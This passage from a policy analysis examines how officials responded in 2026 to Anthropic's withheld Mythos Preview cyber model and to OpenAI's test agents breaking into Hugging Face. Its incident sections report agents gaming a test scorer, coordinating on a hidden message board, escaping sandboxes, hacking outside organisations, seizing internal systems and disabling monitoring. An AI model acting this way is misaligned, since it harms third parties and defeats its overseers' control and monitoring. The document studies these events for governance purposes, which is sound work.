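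Coding agents were also less familiar than chatbots. The Next Web reports that roughly 17 percent of organisations and fewer than 1 percent of individuals used Codex, while nearly everyone at OpenAI did. Legislators were therefore less likely to have tried a coding agent or to hear about one from voters.

Another obstacle was that nobody had a good way to measure automated research. A legislator who read that engineers were producing eight times as much code could not tell whether AI progress had doubled or hardly changed. Legislators writing bills in 2025 also had no comprehensive list of the tasks involved. In June 2026 Epoch AI published what it called a first attempt at one, with more than sixty entries rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI had automated them. That September, OpenAI used the list's main categories to classify its agents' work and found that high-level planning was still a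 minimal part of it.

Officials could also reasonably doubt the danger. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics, however, were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers. The interviewees were probably more concerned than the field as a whole, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers found some of them through papers on the subject and contacts from an AI safety programme.

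As with other uncertain risks from frontier models, this doubt is a better argument against bans than against reporting rules. The interviewed researchers disagreed about whether governments should set firm limits, but almost all favoured more transparency. The limited attention therefore seems to reflect a lack of information and good measures more than a considered judgement that the risk was small.

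## Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from the public

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Finance ministers and central bankers meeting in Washington that month spent much of their week discussing the model, which most of them had never used. Within two months, Mythos Preview had led to urgent talks in at least three countries and an executive order in the United States.

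### From internal use to the announcement

Anthropic saw early in training that Mythos Preview would probably be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before giving a model to its staff, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

The public learned of the model by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. One was a draft blog post that described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities, expensive to run and not ready for general release. According to the draft, the model would go first to organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic blamed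 human error and confirmed that some customers were already testing the model.

Some officials already knew about Mythos. On 29 March, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April that these warnings had begun at least a month earlier, which would put them about two weeks after internal use began. That date is less certain because Fortune relied on Axios's reporting.

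On 7 April Anthropic announced a restricted release called Project Glasswing. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations also received access, and the company offered up to $100 million in free use. Participants would have to pay after that, so Mythos Preview was a commercial product of a kind. But the general public could not use it, and Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's emergency services office, told readers not to think of it as a "public consumer product".

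Anthropic wrote that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. Three days after the announcement, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned a general release of this version.

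### What the model could do

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write exploits, which are working methods of using such flaws, for many of them without human help. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

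Anthropic could not publish most of its evidence without helping attackers, so it gave technical details only for flaws that developers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had that text in April. Until then, outsiders can't judge from the hash how serious the flaw is.

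The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published independent test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

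The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI tested a newer version in May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that there were two versions and that Glasswing partners had received the stronger one on 7 April. The first test had therefore understated the capabilities available to those partners.

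### The financial regulators respond

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use | Days since the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 0 | – |
| 26 March | The leak reveals the model | 30 | 0 |
| About 31 March | US Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent question technology executives | about 35 | about 5 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model; Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell meet bank chiefs | 42 | 12 |
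| 10 April | The Bank of Canada meets major banks | 45 | 15 |
| 12 April | The Financial Times reports urgent talks among UK authorities | 47 | 17 |
| Week of 13 April | Officials discuss the model at the IMF and World Bank meetings | 48 or more | 18 or more |
| 22 April | UK financial institutions and authorities meet | 57 | 27 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order | 98 | 68 |

According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the largest banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models. They arranged the meeting at short notice, although many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the whole financial system, not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

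None of Anthropic's examples specifically involved a financial institution. The closest was a browser flaw that could let one website read data from another, such as the victim's bank.

The Canadian meeting took place the day after Bloomberg revealed the American one. A Bank of Canada spokesperson told Karadeglija (2026) that the Canadian meeting was a chance for members of an existing group to share information about cyber-related events. CFJC Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos shows need to ‘come to grips’ with AI risks* (2026) reports that a week later the bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, said financial systems needed to confront the risks from such models.

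In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, Reuters (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. They planned to brief banks through a standing group of industry leaders and officials. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, named Mythos in a speech on 15 April, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that the group met a week later and declared the industry "prepared". But on 15 May, in a joint statement on the FCA website, the three authorities warned that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, at greater speed and lower cost.

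The response at the IMF is especially informative because Mythos was not what officials had planned to discuss. *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times article republished in The Irish Times, reports that until just over a week before, most had expected to talk about the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Mythos dominated their discussions instead. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she did not think a governance framework for such risks existed.

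### How fast this was

Anthropic used the model internally for 30 days before the public learned of it through a leak, and for 42 days before announcing it. US officials questioned technology executives about 5 days after the leak and met the banks after 12 days. The public was therefore unaware of the model for longer than officials took to act once it was disclosed.

The 5-day figure is less certain than the others. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the call took place a week before the announcement. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes a similar call later in April. There may have been two calls, or one account may have the wrong date. The bank meeting is the earliest action with a firm date.

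ChatGPT and Mythos each eventually led to an executive order, which allows a rough comparison. President Biden's order on AI came eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, while President Trump's came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Biden's order covered much more, and by 2026 governments had AI testing institutes that did not exist when ChatGPT appeared, so the shorter gap doesn't mean that officials cared more about Mythos.

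### Capability or publicity?

Officials may have responded quickly because the capability was dangerous, even though it came without a consumer product. Or they may have responded to a publicity event for which Anthropic chose the date, the examples and the first users.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier favoured the second reading, calling the episode "very much a PR play by Anthropic, and it worked", The Next Web reports. Anthropic also had a reason to want officials' attention, since it was in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its software for all lawful purposes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 17 April that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It also quoted a complaint that Anthropic was using its "cyber weapon" to find friends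 in government.

But the announcement can't have started the American response. Bessent and Powell met the banks the day it came out, so they must have begun preparing before Anthropic officially published anything. The meeting was also private, and the public learned of it only when sources told Bloomberg. Politicians who wanted credit for reacting to a famous model would have had little reason to keep the meeting private.

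The leak could have prompted the American response instead. Anthropic apparently did not choose when it happened, though the leaked draft blog post was the company's own description of the model. If Fortune is right about when the private warnings started, officials had known of the danger for about ten days when the White House published its plan for AI legislation on 20 March. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* describes that plan as largely giving American companies free rein. Either the warnings had not reached the people who wrote the plan, or a private warning was not enough to change their minds.

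Outside the United States, publicity seems to have mattered more. News reports of the leak had revealed the model in March, but most participants in the IMF meetings did not expect to discuss it until after the announcement. By then they had seen Anthropic's evidence and knew that Bessent and Powell had summoned the banks. Regulators may have been responding to one another as much as to the model.

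Few of these officials could check Anthropic's claims themselves. The US Treasury was still seeking access a week after its secretary had warned the banks, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would normally help utilities and other essential services respond, had been briefed but still had no access on 21 April. The NSA did have access, even though it belongs to the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. European regulators complained that most of them had been unable to test the model.

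Which officials led the response depended on more than who had the best information. Bessent supervised a sector that could be seriously harmed, and he could quickly bring its leaders together. The Bank of Canada and the Bank of England already had groups for discussing threats to the financial system. Water and gas utilities were also at risk, but Axios found that security firms serving them had little presence in the first release. The administration had also cut CISA's budget and staff. An official with a clear responsibility and an existing way to act may therefore matter more to governance attention than a product with millions of users.

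Withholding the model may itself have drawn attention. Opus 4.6 was publicly available and could already find unknown vulnerabilities. In February OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable at cybersecurity tasks. Neither is known to have led to a comparable meeting with bank chiefs. When a company turns down customers because its model is dangerous, officials have some reason to believe the warning. But Mythos Preview was expensive to run and Anthropic hadn't planned to sell it widely, so the company may have given up less than it appeared to by holding the model back.

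This comparison counts against the claim that a capability gets less attention without a consumer product. Mythos Preview was more capable than the two public models, which probably explains part of the difference, but its lack of public users clearly did not stop officials from noticing it. Officials did, however, depend on Anthropic to tell them what it could do. If the company had kept both the model and its findings secret, and the leak had not happened, finance ministers would probably have spent the week discussing private credit and government debt as planned.

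The officials worried that criminals or hostile states would obtain such a model and attack banks. Their reported discussions were about protecting systems from outside attackers, not about what a model might do inside the company that built it, even though Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement and the company disclosed that early versions had occasionally taken reckless actions.

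### Was the danger overstated?

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, thought officials were overreacting. He said people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", when companies could protect themselves by using AI to strengthen their software. The Wall Street Journal reported his remark in an article that SarkariForms reposted as *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*.

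Schneier's more technical objection was that the security firm AISLE had used older, cheaper models, available to anyone, to find some of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. If those models could find the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview would protect less than Anthropic suggested. But Schneier accepted that finding a flaw is different from turning it into a working attack.

In June, Epoch AI compared the public evidence on these two abilities. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered equally good, was about three months ahead. Comparisons of the two models had been confusing partly because some tests used a weaker early version of Mythos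 Preview and others were too easy for both models to show a difference.

Anthropic's researchers had also been more worried about the model exploiting flaws than discovering them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that they were most concerned about its ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete one.

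The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations reported 2.4 times as many serious vulnerabilities in April as their 2025 average, and 3.6 times as many in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so companies may have found more mainly because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already tried several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, though Mythos Preview was better at judging which ones mattered.

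Officials therefore had good reason to worry, even if some coverage exaggerated how new the danger was. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's public launch did not cause a cyber catastrophe, but that is weak reassurance about a model that is much better at writing exploits. Repairs by Anthropic's partners may also have helped prevent one.

Even a real danger didn't necessarily justify a restricted release. Some security experts and open-source developers told Fortune that everyone would be safer if all defenders could use Mythos Preview, not just Anthropic's chosen partners. But a general release would also have given the model to attackers, who need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find and fix many. Withholding it gave defenders a head start, though probably a short one. Graham expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 18 months, and Anthropic's policy chief,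 Jack Clark, told a conference that Mythos was not a "special model", as Fortune (2026) reported.

### The change in US policy

The US government stayed involved after the initial alarm. In late April the White House invited companies from several industries to discuss how to use Mythos safely, and it planned to use their advice in a possible executive action, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 29 April. Officials also began to influence who could have the model. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* relays a Wall Street Journal report that they opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more organisations. They cited security, but one source said they also feared that the extra customers would use up computing power the government needed for its own access to the model.

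In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in August 2024. Mythos can't explain the earlier agreements and may not fully explain the new ones, but the center's director linked the new ones to the national security implications of frontier AI.

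An executive order proved harder to agree on, and officials who thought Mythos mattered could still disagree about whether rules would help. Hassett compared the planned oversight to the approval process for new drugs, which alarmed some of the administration's allies. Bessent thought the White House's top cyber official was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Trump postponed the signing on 21 May. According to Lawfare, Sacks had reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system and help China take the lead.

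Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 74 days after the White House published its hands-off plan. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. The order created classified tests, which the NSA would run, and a period in which the government could examine a model early. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the revision cut this period from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Both versions were voluntary and ruled out a mandatory licence.

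In the May draft, the review period came before a developer gave a model to other trusted partners, not before a public release. If the same rule had applied to Mythos Preview, a full 30-day review would have had to begin by 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff received the model, because customers were already testing it on 26 March. A rule tied to outside access can therefore lead to an early review, but only if the developer plans to share the model.

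The administration soon went beyond voluntary measures. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5, a limited version, to the general public. Ten days after the order, according to KIRO 7, the government directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, and the company disabled both. The directive treated the public model and the restricted one alike, as we would expect if officials cared more about what the models could do than about how many people could use them.

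Other companies adjusted too. OpenAI consulted the administration before previewing its most advanced cyber model and limited access to it. Members of Congress were working on bills that would make some government checks mandatory.

The June order gave the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies 60 days for further work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The government finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or what happens if a participating company's model does badly. Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because publishing them could reveal methods of attack or let developers train their models to pass.

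## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this, whereas the alarm over Mythos Preview in April had been about people misusing a model. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the case shows how officials respond when a system without a consumer product harms another company.

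### What the agents did

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in involved two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also offers to customers. The other was a research model of similar scale, trained to be persistent, that only a few staff used.

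The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied records from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating on an improvised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

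The incident began with tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks.

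They then attacked Hugging Face anyway. Agents expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, and METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer that OpenAI used made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had at first described the break-in as an attempt to obtain the test solutions.

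METR's conclusion about the motive relies on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR stated that the company removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. The exact numbers are therefore less certain than the general picture, which OpenAI's own account supports. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether the wording contributed to the break-in.

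Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical. Others noted that it was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The harm was small compared with what agents with that much access could have done.

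Someone testing ChatGPT from outside would probably have concluded that such an attack was very unlikely. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributed only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the internal model. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software.

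### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face discovered the break-in, and the public heard about it before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders link suspicious activity to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
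| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's responders; the developer of the affected software hears of the flaw the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity on its own systems | OpenAI |
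| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The company had detected it partly with AI that sorts through security data and had reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model the attacker had used. The attack still drew press attention. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published a day before OpenAI came forward, called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

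OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI received the alert about its own systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. The name of an internal OpenAI server had also turned up in Hugging Face's records.

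The public heard of the attack five days after it began and of OpenAI's role five days after that. The earlier warning signs took much longer to become public. OpenAI's staff noticed the first in late May, and about ten weeks later, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, the company described how agents had been using message boards since May.

Nearly everything outsiders know about those missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation did not cover the company's safeguards or how well it handled the incident, and OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine. OpenAI admits that its staff should have responded earlier. It says leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the message board was, and that its monitoring of agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its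 security team more than a day before the break-in.

### What might have stayed unknown

If the agents had done everything except enter another company's systems, OpenAI would still have received the alert of 19 July, because it concerned OpenAI's own computers. But Hugging Face would have had nothing to announce, and regulators would have had no obvious reason to ask questions. After the outage in early July, OpenAI privately reported the flaw to the software's developer and restarted its tests on 7 July. OpenAI is not known to have told the public that agents had taken over one of its services.

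OpenAI might have published some of this eventually, since it says it wants the rest of the industry to learn from the incident, but California's lawsuit gives reason to doubt that it would have published most of it. According to Xinhua, the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These figures come from one side of a legal dispute, and "lost control" could cover anything from a trivial breach of instructions to a serious attack.

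A break-in at an outside organisation can also go unnoticed. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only by going back through its records, and *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to detect an AI attacker because it is an AI company that was already using AI for security. If the agents had chosen a less watchful target and stopped on 13 July, before they set off the alert at OpenAI, perhaps nobody would have found out.

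### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which refers to OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier and encourages other laboratories to review their tests. In each case, a Claude model reached the internet during a test involving an outside contractor's environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had searched more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026).

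Meta's case became public in the first week of August. A Reuters story in Shepparton News relays a report by The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an unidentified company and altered its internal systems. Irregular, a company involved in the test, attributed the breach to the same problem with the testing environment that Anthropic had described. Meta's and Anthropic's models had mistakenly been left with access to the open internet, whereas OpenAI's agents reached it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

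According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published not long before, had documented dozens of broadly similar incidents across the major AI companies. None of them is known to have led to inquiries like those that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

### How officials responded

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement and one day after Anthropic's, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

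American states responded within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, ordered the company to keep everything related to the intrusion. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that it had joined them in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which described the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", although the public never had access to it. The attorneys general evidently did not need a consumer product to act, even if one office described the model as though it were one.

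Meta's incident prompted the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) to write a letter in early August calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose problems in tests of frontier models. The Office argued that Congress should not wait for a more serious incident. There was also a push that month to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier models. These proposals concerned what happens inside a company during testing, which most of the year's state AI laws did not address.

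The Commission then widened its questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. These requests for information, sent by late August, were its first regulatory move under the AI Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation. The incidents may not be the only reason for the requests, since the Commission had just received its new powers and would probably have used them soon anyway.

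*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, discussed the requests in two speeches in October. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, and included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

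On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that these could begin that month or in January, and that a company could be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

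### California's lawsuit

California has gone furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company admitted its role. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. The state argues that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

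The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim relies on a law about frontier models. Bonta wants a court to order changes at the company, impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation and make it give up any profits from the disputed practices.

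*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. This part of the case does relate to consumer products. A company with hundreds of millions of customers makes many public statements about safety, and a state can compare them with what happens inside the company. Such a claim would be harder to bring against a developer that had made no sales or promises to the public.

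The complaint covers much more than the break-in. Boone notes that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October report that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face thus led a state government to examine how OpenAI supervises agents that the public cannot use.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Its complaint has some basis, because Anthropic and Meta are not known to have faced a similar lawsuit. But OpenAI's incident was more serious. Its agents escaped even though no one had left internet access open to them, hundreds of them worked together, and the company had missed several warnings.

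### Capability, victim or breach?

Officials might have responded to what the agents could do, to the harm they did to an outsider, or simply to their escape from their developer's control. The four incidents differ in ways that help separate these explanations.

| Incident | Outside victim | How the agents got past the limits | Known official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | One, named | Exploited unknown flaws | Letter from 15 attorneys general, California lawsuit, Commission inquiries |
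| OpenAI, its own computers | None | Exploited flaws | No separate inquiry known |
| Anthropic | Three, unnamed | A setup mistake left the internet open | Commission inquiries |
| Meta | One, unnamed | A setup mistake left the internet open | Letter from the Senate |

The second OpenAI incident is the most useful comparison. On 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI research computers. In a separate test the same day, agents running on another unreleased model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to an internal service, then obtained credentials for other parts of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says this second model belongs to the same family as Astra, its next flagship. The agents were at least comparable to those in the Hugging Face case in both their abilities and their disregard for the limits of the test.

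The agents' takeover of OpenAI's research computers drew little attention of its own. The attorneys general asked for material about the intrusion at Hugging Face, including other accounts and services the agents had used for it. Stanciuc reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU organisations. California's complaint centres on Hugging Face. If officials had been responding to capability or to the escape itself, they should have been about as interested in the takeover.

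The two episodes are hard to compare because OpenAI disclosed them together. Its 21 July announcement mentioned that the models had moved through its research systems, and the details came out in August, when officials were already asking about Hugging Face. Officials may have treated the whole month as one incident. There are also good legal reasons for the difference, since a break-in at another company gives a state someone to protect, while agents that damage their developer's own computers have not obviously wronged anyone else.

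The incidents at Anthropic and Meta also suggest that having an outside victim mattered more than the capability involved. Neither incident involved a sophisticated escape, but officials responded to both within about a week. The size of the response is harder to explain this way, because the states pursued OpenAI, which had one main target, even though Anthropic's models entered three organisations. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did, while Anthropic's victims remained anonymous and most had noticed nothing. Victims who speak publicly probably draw more attention than those the developer mentions without naming.

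Governance attention doesn't require an outside victim, since finance officials held urgent meetings about Mythos Preview before it was known to have harmed anyone. Both Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in presented a danger to people outside the company that developed the model. That danger was less clear when the agents took over OpenAI's own computers, although a model able to do that could be just as dangerous as one that breaks into a bank.

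The break-in at Hugging Face also fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event better than ChatGPT's launch. It was sudden and rare, it harmed an identifiable organisation, and policymakers and the public learned of OpenAI's role at about the same time. Attention then spread from the original harm to the wider problem, as one would expect after such an event. By October the Commission was asking developers about containment in general, and in November California was counting incidents that had apparently harmed nobody.

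Much of that attention came from officials working with existing laws, some of which did not fit the case well. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a requirement to test models before public release would not have applied to it.

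## What the law requires before a model is released

A pre-release duty is a legal obligation that applies to a model before its developer offers it to anyone outside the company. It can start when the developer begins training the model, when staff start using it or when something goes wrong. By December 2026, the European Union and three US states had passed laws with some such duties. But under all of these laws, developers must provide the most detailed information only when they offer the model to outsiders.

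### The 2023 reporting rule for training runs

As early as October 2023, an executive order from President Biden required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or intended to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That is about 320 times the amount OpenAI reported for GPT-3. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The reports had to cover the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Companies had to file them even if they never planned to sell the model.

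Biden signed the order eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, so attention that began with a consumer product probably helped produce a rule for models the public could not use. Other events of 2023 may also have contributed, and the rule's drafters were clearly thinking about more than products.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this without a vote in Congress, which repealing a law would have required. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report, describes a sharp turn from governing AI's risks to winning a race against China.

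The computing threshold in Biden's order outlasted the order itself. California, New York and Illinois all adopted 10<sup>26</sup> operations in their own laws, and *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, notes the match with Biden's order.

### The EU AI Act and internal use

The EU AI Act's treatment of internal use is hard to work out because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the AI systems that companies build on them. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model commercially in the EU. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use there, including its own use. The duties for general-purpose models refer only to placing on the market, so they seem at first not to cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

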